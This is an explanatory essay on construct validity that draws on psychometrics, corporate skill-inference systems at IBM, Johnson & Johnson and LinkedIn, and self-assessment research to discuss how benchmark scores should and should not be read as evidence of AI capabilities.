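# Inferring skill from behaviour: what workforce measurement teaches about evaluating AI capabilities

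## How a skill is inferred from behaviour and what makes the inference valid

Skill inference means estimating how good someone is at something from existing records instead of giving them a test. Employers do it whenever they staff a project or promote somebody based on past work. People who evaluate AI models do much the same when they credit a model with a capability because of its results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Neither group can observe the skill directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a *construct*, and *construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of the idea, and most later work, including recent work on AI, builds on it or disputes it.

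### From a record to a decision

In one invented case, Ines, a software engineer, closed 80 bug tickets in six months, and her manager wrote "strong debugging skill" in her file. In another, an AI model repaired 68 of the 100 faulty programs in a benchmark, and its developer advertises the same skill. Each claim, and any action based on it, rests on four steps.

1. *Recording.* Activity leaves a trace, such as a closed ticket or a model's tool call. Some activity leaves none: the afternoon Ines spent talking a colleague out of a wrong diagnosis appears nowhere in the ticket system.
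2. *Scoring.* A rule turns traces into a number. For Ines it is a count of closed tickets, for the model the share of programs that pass a set of tests after its edits.
3. *Interpretation.* Somebody reads the number as a level of debugging skill.
4. *Decision.* The manager puts Ines in charge of outages in the payment system. A customer lets the model patch live code with no human review.

When people interpret a score, a small change of wording can multiply the evidence a claim needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the same evidence, one person concludes that it will also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Anyone can check the first claim by counting right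 answers, but the second is about a construct, mathematical reasoning, which covers a good deal that olympiad problems never touch. This difference in what the score supports holds whatever the system can actually do. Similarly, the claim that a system "has debugging skill" needs a lot of defence, while the claim that it "repaired 68 of these 100 programs" needs almost none.

### What a score is made of

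A simple model shows what can go wrong in interpretation:

observed score = construct + effect of method or setting + random error

The middle term covers every stable influence on the score other than the skill. This includes the kind of tickets Ines's team receives and the model's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. Random error is whatever changes from one repetition to the next, like a week of flu or the randomness in a model's sampling.

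Reliability is how consistent scores are when a measurement is repeated under comparable conditions. Repetition exposes random error and averaging reduces it, but neither helps with the method effect, which recurs every time. Suppose Ines would close 50 tickets in half a year from an ordinary queue, but her queue is full of small interface faults, which let her close 30 more. Her colleague Tomas has an ordinary queue, from which he would close 65 tickets in the same period.

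| | Skill | Effect of the queue | Score in three successive half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50 | +30 | 80, 79, 81 |
| Tomas | 65 | 0 | 64, 66, 65 |

The scores barely move, and they put the weaker debugger first all three times.

The same thing happens across a whole department. If skill contributes 20 units of variance, queues 70 and random error 10, and the three are uncorrelated, the total variance is 100. As long as everyone keeps the same queue, scores from two half-years correlate at (20 + 70) / 100 = 0.90, which most testers would consider a good reliability. Yet skill accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so the correlation between score and skill is the square root of 0.20, about 0.45. If people are randomly reassigned to queues between the two periods, the correlation between the periods drops to 0.20, because skill is then the only component that repeats.

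Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment, calls the average over many repetitions the "true score". The name is misleading here, because Ines's true score of 80 describes her performance with that particular queue. Low reliability still matters, since a score that is mostly noise cannot measure anything, but high reliability does not show what the score measures.

In practice, nobody has the skill column of that table. Cronbach and Meehl thought one could usually hope only for bounds on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the skill. Their example is a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that plausibly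 requires creativity, then 36% is a lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, though a tentative one because the two measures might share something irrelevant. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance, which is a wide interval but more than a benchmark report usually provides.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Bounds like these come from comparing a score with other measures. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of different things, especially things that could explain the score equally well. Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that agreement among indicators is evidence of the construct only to the extent that discriminant evidence has ruled out rival explanations.

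Cronbach and Meehl had already worked through a made-up case in which a measure, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. They then add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. These negligible correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation.

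For Ines, convergent evidence might be her success at finding faults planted in code she has never seen. Discriminant evidence would be a ticket count that does not simply follow the average ticket size in each queue. For models, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) requires that independently built benchmarks for the same task rank or score models alike, and that scores for a capability be uncorrelated with scores for capabilities that are distinct in theory. The second requirement is probably harder to meet. If each new generation of models improves at nearly everything, debugging scores will correlate across models with translation scores, poetry scores and release date, and a high correlation with another debugging benchmark will be weak evidence that either benchmark measures debugging in particular.

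### Messick's two threats

Messick sorts the ways a score can misrepresent a construct under two headings, and holds that both are at work in every assessment.

*Construct underrepresentation* means that a measure leaves out part of the construct. Ines's ticket count omits the faults she traced and handed to another team, and the reports she correctly dismissed as user error. A benchmark that supplies a failing test with each faulty program omits the part of debugging where someone has to work out what to look for after a customer writes "it's slow sometimes".

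*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a history exam involves so much reading that poor readers who know the history lose marks. Irrelevant easiness raises them, and Messick's example is a musician who sight-reads beautifully because the piece is familiar. Ines's easy queue is another example. Data contamination also makes a test irrelevantly easy, because the model's training data contained the test items and, as Freiesleben notes, the test may then measure memory for answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 faulty programs, with their repairs, were in the training data, and the model repairs 38 of those and 30 of the other 60. It scores 68 and would score about 68 again if retested, but it would repair only about half of a set of new programs. Freiesleben also cites evidence, from a review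 of 445 AI benchmarks, that scores on many of them reflect capabilities unrelated to the one named.

Messick acknowledges that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Skill in communicating mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, whether knowing a particular codebase counts as part of debugging skill depends on what the manager wants to measure. If the manager only wants to predict how Ines will do next year on the same code, her familiarity with it is a good predictor and belongs in the score, but if the manager means a skill she would carry to another firm, it is contamination. Realistic tasks do not remove this difficulty. Messick warns that people cope with lifelike simulations partly by using clues in the context. The same warning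 applies to assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated job tasks, and to realistic agent benchmarks.

### Three accounts of what validity is

Knowing the threats helps an evaluator decide what to look for, but it does not settle what must be true for the claim "this score measures debugging skill" to be justified. There are three main positions on this question.

**A network of expected relations.** According to Cronbach and Meehl, explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a *nomological network*. Its laws may connect constructs to one another or to things people can observe, but a construct is admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve something observable. Evidence for validity is evidence that the score behaves as the network predicts.

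The debugging claim would then need a written list of predictions that could fail. Experienced engineers should outscore novices, but with some overlap, because too close a match would be suspicious. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with schoolchildren's age. Scores should also rise after training in how to isolate faults. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a rule about coaching that also applies to a model that has practised on benchmark-like problems. The benchmark can still be said to measure the skill if the practice also improves the model's repairs elsewhere, but not if only the benchmark score improves. They also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. One such study found that a US Navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

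Few people do all this, even in psychology. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that researchers use the term construct validity widely but seldom run the network tests, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers are better placed, because it is easier to run one model on fifty more benchmarks than to give one person fifty tests. They still need a network to test, and Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human cognitive abilities, and revise it as results come in, while treating most early mismatches as faults in the benchmarks. Treating mismatches that way looks risky, because a model's abilities may fit together differently from a person's. A model with strong reasoning scores and weak working memory, for example, would contradict the human theory even if the benchmarks were sound,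 and researchers would then be repairing benchmarks that work.

Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself. "Score" covers any summary of consistent performance, including work samples and portfolios, so a ticket count qualifies. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, objected that the literature explained how to gather evidence far better than it explained which evidence a given case needed. He proposed choosing evidence to suit the intended interpretation. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, describes the resulting argument as a chain from a single observation to a final decision.

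*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this to machine learning. A measurement supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, so the evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions, collects evidence for and against each, and then narrows the conclusion to what the supported assumptions justify. The paper's test case is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark long used to gauge progress in computer vision. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did roughly 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking held. The claim that one model is better than another therefore largely carries over to image classification in general, but the absolute scores do not.

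Under this account, the manager and the customer have to defend the fourth step as well as the third. Besides showing that Ines debugs well, somebody must argue that a ticket count is a sensible basis for assigning the payment system, that it is fair to engineers with harder queues, and that using it will not cause harm elsewhere. Messick distinguishes measurement problems, which count against validity, from questions of policy. Tomas losing a promotion because of his queue would be a measurement problem, while an outcome people dislike that follows from an accurate score would be a question of policy.

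Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to combining two concerns he considers incompatible, what a score means and whether to use it. Shepard (2016) answers that test design always starts from a purpose, so validation should address particular uses too. Cizek's separation is more useful when the evaluator and the decision-maker are different people, as they usually are with AI models, because a benchmark's designers cannot vouch for every customer's deployment. But someone still has to justify using the score, and separating the questions makes that step easy to neglect.

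Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that all this is far too complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations, however many, are at best signs of this causal link. The claim about Ines's debugging would need some real attribute of hers and an explanation of how having more of it leads to more closed tickets.

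In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argue that a causal explanation of differences between people does not necessarily hold for changes within one person. Tomas may outscore someone else because he is more skilled, but it does not follow that his own score would rise if he improved. Likewise, a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may be a poor measure of how another month of training changed one of them.

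For AI models, the obstacle is the existence condition. Interpretability researchers have looked for attributes inside the network and traced mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or facts about Paris. Freiesleben judges this evidence too fragmentary to support talk of "reasoning" as an inner cause, and rejects the causal account for language models largely on that ground. This seems too quick, because the fact that nobody can yet show a cause is a reason to hold the claim tentatively, rather than to adopt a definition under which it is better supported.

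Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to justify believing in it. That works most of the time, but the two accounts can be harder to reconcile in a case like Ines's. Suppose her ticket count predicts next year's count very well because she will have the same queue, and her manager uses it only to plan staffing for that queue. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the count invalid as a measure of debugging skill, however well the planning goes. Messick and Kane could approve the use, provided the manager stops calling the count a measure of debugging skill.

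## How employers infer skills from work records

A company with half a million employees cannot easily test each of them on everything it might need them to do. Varshney, Wang and colleagues at IBM wrote in *Predicting and Recommending Skills in the Social Enterprise* (2013) that when a large company adds skills to its list, collecting assessments from all employees often takes several months or a year. They proposed estimating skills from records the company already held.

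Employers want such estimates partly because many now try to choose people by skill instead of by degree, tenure or job title. In *Can Skills-Based Practices Deliver?*, work psychologists Curnow and Belwalkar (2026) find that adoption of this approach has outpaced peer-reviewed research, so it is too early to say what effects it has. They worry in particular about employers who drop degree requirements and then rely on self-assessments or unstructured interviews. They prefer work samples, structured interviews and job-knowledge tests.

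A skill-inference system has five parts. A taxonomy lists the skills the company cares about. Data sources, such as résumés, course completions and project tickets, provide evidence of those skills. A model uses this evidence to estimate each employee's skills, and a scale converts each estimate into a proficiency level, such as "Python, 4 out of 5". The company then checks the levels against another source, often the employee's own opinion. Only this check tests whether the levels are accurate, and it is usually the weakest part of the systems that companies have described publicly.

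### Agreeing on what the skills are

*IBM's Global Talent Management Strategy* (Boudreau, 2010) describes how IBM set out in 2003 to match people to work the way a supply chain matches parts to products, expecting to spend more than $100 million over five to seven years. But IBM had no equivalent of stock numbers for people. The job title "IT architect" described different work in different divisions. Even a more specific label, such as "certified" in a programming language, meant different things depending on the country and the training programme. IBM therefore started by writing its own list, the Expertise Taxonomy.

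Curnow and Belwalkar describe the reverse problem, in which competing lists use different names for overlapping skills and workers cannot tell which ones employers will value. Both problems carry over to the model. If "certified" means two weeks of training in one country and a year in another, two employees can have identical records but very different skills, and more data about the label will not show the difference.

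### Filling in a table that is almost empty

By 2013 IBM's taxonomy held about 20,000 skills, and the company had about half a million employees. A table with a row for each employee and a column for each skill would have about 10 billion cells, nearly all of them blank. Varshney and colleagues proposed predicting the blanks with *matrix completion*, a technique that online shops and film services already used to guess what a customer would like.

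In principle a blank cell could hold any value, so the method needs an assumption. Theirs was that employees and skills fall into a fairly small number of patterns. In mathematical terms, the table has low rank. The simplest case is a table with one pattern, where every row is a multiple of every other:

| | Python | Data pipelines | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Tomas | 2 | 2 | ? |

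Tomas's known ratings are half of Ines's, so the missing one must be 1. With more patterns, say *k* of them, the model gives each employee *k* numbers and each skill *k* numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying them in pairs and adding up:

predicted rating = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₖyₖ

Here the x's belong to the employee and the y's to the skill. With 20 patterns, about 10.4 million numbers describe IBM's table of 10 billion cells. If every employee had rated 50 skills, the company would have 25 million ratings to estimate those numbers from, even though the ratings would fill only a quarter of one percent of the table.

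This does not help with a new employee, whose row is blank, or a new skill, whose column is blank. For those cases, Varshney and colleagues added *side information*. For employees, it included their place in the organisation, their membership of technical communities, and keywords from material they had posted or read on the company's internal networks. For skills, it included the written definition. The model can then place a new employee near others with similar activity, and a new skill near others with similar descriptions.

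Wang, Varshney and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise assessment with multi-cue semantic information*, tested matrix completion on data from a large multinational company and reported that the extra cues improved both the coverage and the accuracy of skill assessment. They scored the results as yes-or-no recommendations, which are an easier target than skill levels. The system IBM went on to deploy, described in *Predicting Employee Expertise for Talent Management in the Enterprise* (2014), instead used supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples, to predict an employee's job role and specialty. A job role is easier to verify than a skill, but an employer can know that Ines is a database specialist without knowing how good she is. By 2020, according to myHRfuture's *How does IBM use AI and Analytics to Measure Employee Skillsets?*, IBM had inferred both skills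 and proficiency levels for all 350,000 of its employees.

### What a model learns from self-ratings

The numbers in a table like IBM's are largely self-assessments. Varshney and colleagues describe self-assessment as a common technique with several problems. Employees misunderstand cryptic skill descriptions, disagree about what the levels mean, or ignore the request. Even a willing and knowledgeable employee may not know which of thousands of skills to rate. They add that managers' ratings have many of the same problems.

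A model fitted to those cells can save a lot of form-filling, but it predicts what employees would say about a skill if asked, not whether they have it.

A low-rank model can correct some errors in the answers. If Ines misreads one description and enters a 5 where she meant a 1, her other ratings, and those of people like her, bring the estimate back down. But the model does not correct consistent generosity, which is a method effect. Suppose Ines is at level 3 in every skill but gives herself a 4 for each one she rates. Adding a point to every cell in a row is a simple pattern (it raises the rank of the table by at most one), so the model easily reproduces it and predicts 4 for the skills she left blank.

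The usual test of such a model would not reveal this. Researchers hide some of the known ratings, have the model predict them, and count the errors. If they hide one of Ines's 4s, the model predicts 4 and is marked correct. A better model that recovered her real level of 3 would score worse.

Varshney and colleagues also wanted the system to remind employees to re-evaluate their skills whenever the predictions and the ratings differed significantly. These reminders might catch real mistakes, but they also move the ratings towards the model's predictions. If Tomas rates himself 2 in statistics, sees that the system predicts 4, and settles on 3, the disagreement has halved without any new evidence of his skill. His new rating may then enter the data for the next version of the system. They also suggested endorsements from coworkers, which would bring in another person's judgment, but feared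 that public endorsements could turn into self-promotion.

### Johnson & Johnson's one-point rule

The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson ran its first trial of skill inference with IBM, according to OneTen's *Research Snapshot*. Eastwood's *How companies can use AI to find and close skills gaps* describes the system that followed, which began with the company's 4,000 technologists. Its taxonomy, far smaller than IBM's, had 41 "future-ready" skills, such as master data management and robotic process automation, chosen for what the company would need in five to ten years.

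The evidence came from four systems: the human resources system, the recruiting database, the learning management system and one project management platform. For a skill like robotic process automation, these might hold a job title, a claim on a résumé, a finished course and some project tickets. Only the tickets record work, and even they may not show who solved the problem or how well. A large language model used this evidence to score each technologist from 0 to 5 on each of the 41 skills, producing up to 164,000 scores. The company also asked the technologists to rate themselves on the same scale, and considered the scores usable if the two ratings differed by less than one point.

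That rule is much easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose every technologist rates themselves 3 or 4 in master data management, which is plausible for professionals rating a skill from their own field. A model that ignores all the evidence and gives everybody 3.5 is then never off by more than half a point. All 4,000 of its scores satisfy the rule, but they are identical, so they can't be used to tell who is more skilled.

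The trick still works quite well when the self-ratings are more spread out. If 10% of technologists choose 1, 15% choose 2, 35% choose 3, 30% choose 4 and 10% choose 5, the constant 3.5 passes for 65% of them. A real model would have to beat 65% before its pass rate counted in its favour. A more useful check would be whether, within one skill, the people the model scores higher also rate themselves higher. The constant model fails this check because it gives everyone the same score. But passing it would still only show that a model can predict self-ratings.

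The rule also discards the scores from which the company could have learned most. When the score inferred from the records is 4 and the worker's own rating is 2, one of them is wrong, and a short work sample could settle which. Jim Swanson, the company's chief information officer, wrote in The Enterprisers Project's *Building a learning culture with AI* that the programme had revealed employees with strong skills that the company hadn't known about. If those scores passed the one-point rule, the employees already knew they had the skills. The company still learned something useful, but it would have learned the same from a questionnaire.

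How much the agreement shows also depends on whether the technologists had seen the model's score before they rated themselves. Eastwood describes comparing two ratings on the same scale. In Swanson's account, employees receive the model's results and say whether they agree, and their managers then rate them too. The company may have done both at different times. If employees saw the model's score first, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because someone hesitating between 3 and 4 who has just read "4" will probably choose 4.

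### What the safeguards protect

Johnson & Johnson limited how it used these scores. Employees could opt out. The company removed identities from the data, used it in aggregate for workforce planning, and told employees that it would not use the results in their performance reviews. Employees and managers could also review and adjust the model's inferences, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI for mapping employee skills*.

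These limits are sensible for a measure of unknown accuracy because they reduce the harm a wrong score can do to the person it describes. They may also have improved the measurement. Nick van der Meulen, an MIT researcher who studied the programme, told Eastwood that promising to use the results only for development reduced bias in the self-ratings. People have less reason to inflate a rating that cannot affect their review.

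Aggregation protects less than it seems to, because averaging over a region does not remove an error that the whole region shares. Executives received heat maps of skill by region and business line, and van der Meulen gave the example of using them to decide to spend training money on decision science in Europe. If European technologists rated themselves half a point lower than equally skilled Americans did, and the company kept only model scores close to those ratings, the map would show a European weakness even if none existed. Opting out could also distort the averages if the people who leave differ in skill from those who stay.

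The company reported that use of its professional development system rose 20% after the first round, and the Gothenburg account associates the platform with more internal mobility and lower voluntary attrition in digital roles. These results don't show that the scores are accurate, because an employer that takes a visible interest in people's careers and points them to courses and openings might get much the same effect with rough estimates.

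A company can also relax its limits on how skill scores are used without changing the scores. An article from SHRM, a professional association for human resources, says the company's list has roughly 5,000 skills and brings skills data into hiring and workforce planning. IBM went further, using a machine-learning model to inform salary decisions as part of a strategy to "make skills a currency", according to another SHRM article, written from inside IBM. Kane's view of validation is that each new use of a score needs its own evidence. Agreement within a point of an employee's self-rating may be enough for recommending a course, but it is weak grounds for paying that employee less.

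### Contact with a topic and skill in it

A course certificate, a job title and a post about databases all show *exposure*, meaning that somebody has had contact with databases. *Proficiency* is how well the person can use them. Companies have many records of exposure and few of proficiency, so a system that uses whatever is on file will tend to measure exposure and report it as a level of proficiency. IBM's side information even included counts of what employees had read.

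Engineers at LinkedIn, the professional network, tried to separate a skill's relevance to a member from the member's expertise in it. *Personalized Expertise Search at LinkedIn* (Ha-Thuc, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2016) points out that Java is relevant to the profiles of both a new computer science graduate and James Gosling, who created the language, although their expertise in it is very different. Evidence of expertise was hard to find, so the engineers used seniority, page views, endorsements, the attention a member's posts attracted, rank in the job title, how often recruiters got in touch, and relevance itself. Most of these measure standing in a profession. Standing surely goes along with skill to some extent, but a manager who last wrote Java ten years ago could still have high standing.

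Ha-Thuc and colleagues weighted the ingredients by training a classifier to separate experts from non-experts. The experts came from lists of conference speakers, contributors to Apache open-source software and influential authors, and from very senior and much-sought-after members. The non-experts included fake profiles and ordinary members paired with random skills. A classifier could separate these groups very well and still be unable to tell a good Java programmer from a mediocre one.

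They then used matrix completion to fill in the rest of the table, which had 350 million members and 40,000 skills. Members could list at most 50 skills, so at least 99.9% of the cells were unknown. The method chooses the numbers for members and skills that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all cells of c × (score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers)

The second term keeps the numbers small to stop the model from fitting noise. The weight *c* is high for known scores and low for unknown ones, which the method treats as zeros. It does so because most people have only a few of the 40,000 skills, so a blank usually means no skill. If a member has a skill but has not listed it, this assumption lowers the estimate.

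One test mixed a known expert with 10,000 other members whose profiles matched the skill and measured how near the top the expert ranked. On a scale from 0 to 1, influential authors scored 0.76, very senior members 0.59 and speakers at Strata, a data conference, 0.50. Apache contributors, whose code anyone can inspect, scored 0.19, and random members scored 0.02. The contributors' low figure doesn't prove that the ranking failed, because a contributor need not be among the best few hundred of 10,000 people. Still, the order of the groups is what one would expect from a ranking that rewards prominence.

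The live tests instead measured how recruiters responded to the results. With the new ranking, recruiters clicked on the top result 31% more often and sent 37% more messages per search. Ha-Thuc and colleagues say that the real goal was hiring, and that messages capture it only partly. The tests show that recruiters found the candidates more appealing, but not whether those candidates were better at Java.

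A language model can read what people actually say about a subject, which ought to be closer to proficiency than a job title is. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Agentic AI Expert Profiler System Architecture for Multidomain Intelligence Modeling*, built a profiler that does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. It scores a person's interview answers from 0 to 3 on terminology, depth, application, rigour and the handling of uncertainty. It combines these into three intermediate scores, weights those, and sorts the person into one of four levels: Novice, Basic, Advanced or Expert. Terminology enters two of the three intermediate scores, so multiplying out the weights gives

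final score = 0.40 × terminology + 0.25 × application + 0.15 × depth + 0.10 × rigour + 0.10 × uncertainty

Someone who scores 1 on everything gets a total of 1.0, which is Basic. If only their terminology score rises to 3, the total becomes 1.8, which is Advanced. A person can therefore move up a level just by using the right words, which people pick up from exposure. A factually wrong answer lowers an average by one point, but that average does not directly enter the final score.

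Adeseye and colleagues checked the profiler only against people's ratings of themselves. Across 82 recorded interviews and 402 live ones, it matched those ratings in 83% to 98% of cases, depending on the topic. The strength of this evidence depends on how the self-ratings were spread, which the paper does not report. If the profiler and the participants both used "Basic" 95% of the time and "Advanced" otherwise, they would agree in 90.5% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In this example, 96% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.58, compared with 0.94 if both spread their ratings evenly over three levels.

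The looser check, which accepts ratings within one level, has the same weakness as Johnson & Johnson's rule. After a single question about security, the profiler was within one level of every participant in the live interviews. But Adeseye and colleagues mention that nobody in their second study claimed to be a novice. With only three levels left, a profiler could ignore the answers, call everyone "Advanced", and still be within one level every time.

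They also tend to explain mismatches in the profiler's favour. They suggest underconfidence where the profiler's rating was higher than the person's own, and overconfidence where it was lower, though they acknowledge that the model sometimes misread an answer. If agreement shows that the profiler is right and disagreement shows that the person is wrong, the comparison cannot count against the profiler. A test of what participants could do would have provided an independent check on both ratings.

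### When the labels come from a similar system

*On the Biased Assessment of Expert Finding Systems* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Ghent University and the company TechWolf, shows how an answer key that comes partly from software can bias an evaluation. The paper studies a benchmark from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, in which the task is to find the right academics for a topic by searching their publications, course descriptions and supervised theses. The answer key lists each academic's topics. At first the academics chose their own topics from more than 2,000, which produced short lists. An automated system then suggested up to 100 more topics to each of them, and 239 academics reviewed the suggestions and confirmed the ones that applied.

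The average list grew from 6.4 topics to 8.6. But the system suggested topics by looking for their own words in a person's documents, so an expert on auctions who always wrote "bidding" might never be offered "auction theory". Decorte and colleagues looked at 290 niche topics, each of which two or three academics had already chosen for themselves. The system had suggested only 125 of these topics to every academic who had chosen them. The words of the topics it missed tended to appear less often in the person's documents.

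They then ran two search methods on the benchmark. BM25 matches words. ColBERT uses a neural network to match meanings, so it can connect "bidding" with "auction". Their scores for mean average precision, which is higher when the right people come nearer the top, were:

| Answer key and search terms | BM25 | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Topics the academics chose themselves | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| The same, plus confirmed suggestions | 56.6 | 46.5 |
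| The fuller key, searched with synonyms | 31.7 | 34.2 |

Adding the suggestions turned a small lead for ColBERT into a ten-point lead for BM25. Replacing each search term with a synonym put ColBERT ahead again. The synonym test is imperfect, because synonyms are bound to hurt a method that matches words, whatever the answer key contains, and because a language model wrote most of them with limited checking. But BM25 overtook ColBERT between the first two rows without any synonyms. The suggestion system tended to miss the same people as BM25, so those people were often missing from the answer key too.

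Having the academics confirm every suggestion didn't help find missing topics. They could reject a wrong topic, but few people will add a correct one that hasn't been suggested to them.

Decorte and colleagues propose a suggestion system with no access to the documents. It starts from the topics a person has already chosen and suggests others that coworkers list alongside them, or that have similar names. It would have suggested 235 of the 290 niche topics to everyone who had chosen them, and it also covered 48% of the topics that the original suggestions had added. Working without the documents removes the bias towards literal words. It probably introduces another bias, because the resulting answer key would favour search methods that infer skills from which ones are listed together, as matrix completion does.

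### Checking one fallible measure against another

Circular validation is checking a measure against something that shares its errors. Suppose two yes-or-no measures of debugging skill are each right about 80% of people. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of people (0.8 × 0.8 where both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 where both are wrong). If they make the same errors, they agree on everyone but are still right about only 80%. So when two imperfect measures agree very often, an evaluator should ask whether they share errors.

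The Tilburg benchmark is an example of this in AI evaluation, because older search software helped write the answers that people used to judge newer search software. The same can happen when a developer has one language model grade another's work and then checks the grades against a third model's. If both graders give higher marks for confident use of technical terms, they will agree about answers that contain a lot of it.

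In one respect, a second AI model is a worse check than the self-ratings used at Johnson & Johnson. Employees can misjudge their own skills, but they know about things the records leave out, such as the afternoon Ines spent talking a colleague out of a wrong diagnosis. Two models given the same text have the same evidence, and if their training was similar, they may well misinterpret it in the same way.

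In another respect, the problem is easier to fix for AI models. Few employers could give 4,000 technologists a fresh work sample in each of 41 skills, but an evaluator can give a model a few hundred new faulty programs overnight and run its repairs against tests that neither the model nor the graders have seen. This works when running the code shows whether a repair is correct. Research plans and legal advice often have no such test, so the evaluator will need people who know the subject to judge the work without first seeing the model's grade.

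## What people and models say about their own abilities

Self-ratings are common in skill inference, both as training data and as the standard for checking a model's estimates. Johnson & Johnson, for instance, accepted an inferred score if it came within a point of the employee's own rating. Whether that makes sense depends on how well people know their own abilities, which psychologists have studied for decades. Researchers have since asked AI models similar questions, and so far the models' answers look less informative than people's.

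### Three ways for self-ratings to be wrong

Inflation means the average self-rating is too high. Weak ranking means higher ratings barely correspond to greater skill. Differential bias means groups with the same skill rate themselves differently. In everyday talk, people call all three overconfidence, but correcting one can leave the others unchanged.

Suppose Ines, Tomas and two colleagues rate their own debugging out of 10, then take a good debugging test marked on the same scale.

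| | Test score | Self-rating | Self-rating minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Priya | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Tomas | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Jonas | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The four people overrate their debugging skill by 2 points on average. Subtracting 2 from every rating corrects the average, which is enough for a manager who only wants to know the group's overall skill. But it doesn't change the order of the ratings, so a manager who needs the two best debuggers would still pick Jonas and Ines, even though Ines is the worst of the four. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores also stays at 0.42.

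Suppose Ines and Jonas belong to a team where people talk themselves up, while Tomas and Priya belong to a more modest one. Ines and Jonas overrate themselves by 3.5 points on average, Tomas and Priya by 0.5. If the manager subtracts each team's average overrating from its members' self-ratings, Jonas and Tomas tie at 6.5, Priya gets 5.5 and Ines 4.5. That is nearly the right order, so much of the weak ranking came from differential bias. But the manager needs test scores from both teams to calculate these corrections, though the self-ratings were supposed to make the test unnecessary.

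### How well people rank themselves

Mabe and West (1982) combined 55 studies that compared people's evaluations of their own ability with a measure of their performance. The correlations averaged 0.29 but varied a lot between studies. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, including that one, and also found an average of 0.29. In the six meta-analyses that dealt with vocational skills, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.36. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found an average of 0.32.

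With a correlation of 0.29, self-ratings predict performance only slightly better than chance. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer picks two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer guessed.

The correlation also varied widely by type of skill. It was 0.63 for competence in a language and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan found closer agreement when the question was specific, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. In their basketball example, people should judge their free throws more accurately than their general basketball skill, and their basketball skill more accurately than their athleticism, because anyone can define athleticism by the sports they play well. Many entries in a corporate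 skills list are also loosely defined, more like athleticism than free throws.

Some of the disagreement between self-ratings and measured performance comes from noise in the performance measures, which include supervisors' evaluations. If such a measure had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to about 0.41 with a noise-free version (0.29 divided by the square root of 0.5), which is still far too low for choosing between two candidates.

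The review *Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) concludes that people generally rate themselves too high, a separate finding that none of these correlations shows. Workera, a company that sells skills tests, described an exception in Fortune. In more than 22,000 cases where users estimated their level before taking an adaptive test, they guessed too low 56% of the time and too high 32% of the time. Underestimation was much rarer in machine learning (17%) than in communicating about AI (69%).

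Workera has an interest in showing that companies need tests, but the result is believable because its users were there to learn and gained little by boasting. The result also depends on the scale. Workera scores people out of 300 and counts a guess as wrong if it misses by more than 10 points, so users who know exactly how good they are can still "underestimate" their skill if they don't know what a score of 180 means. Calling a self-rating inflated is only meaningful if it uses the same units as the test score. Ranking avoids this problem because it needs only the order.

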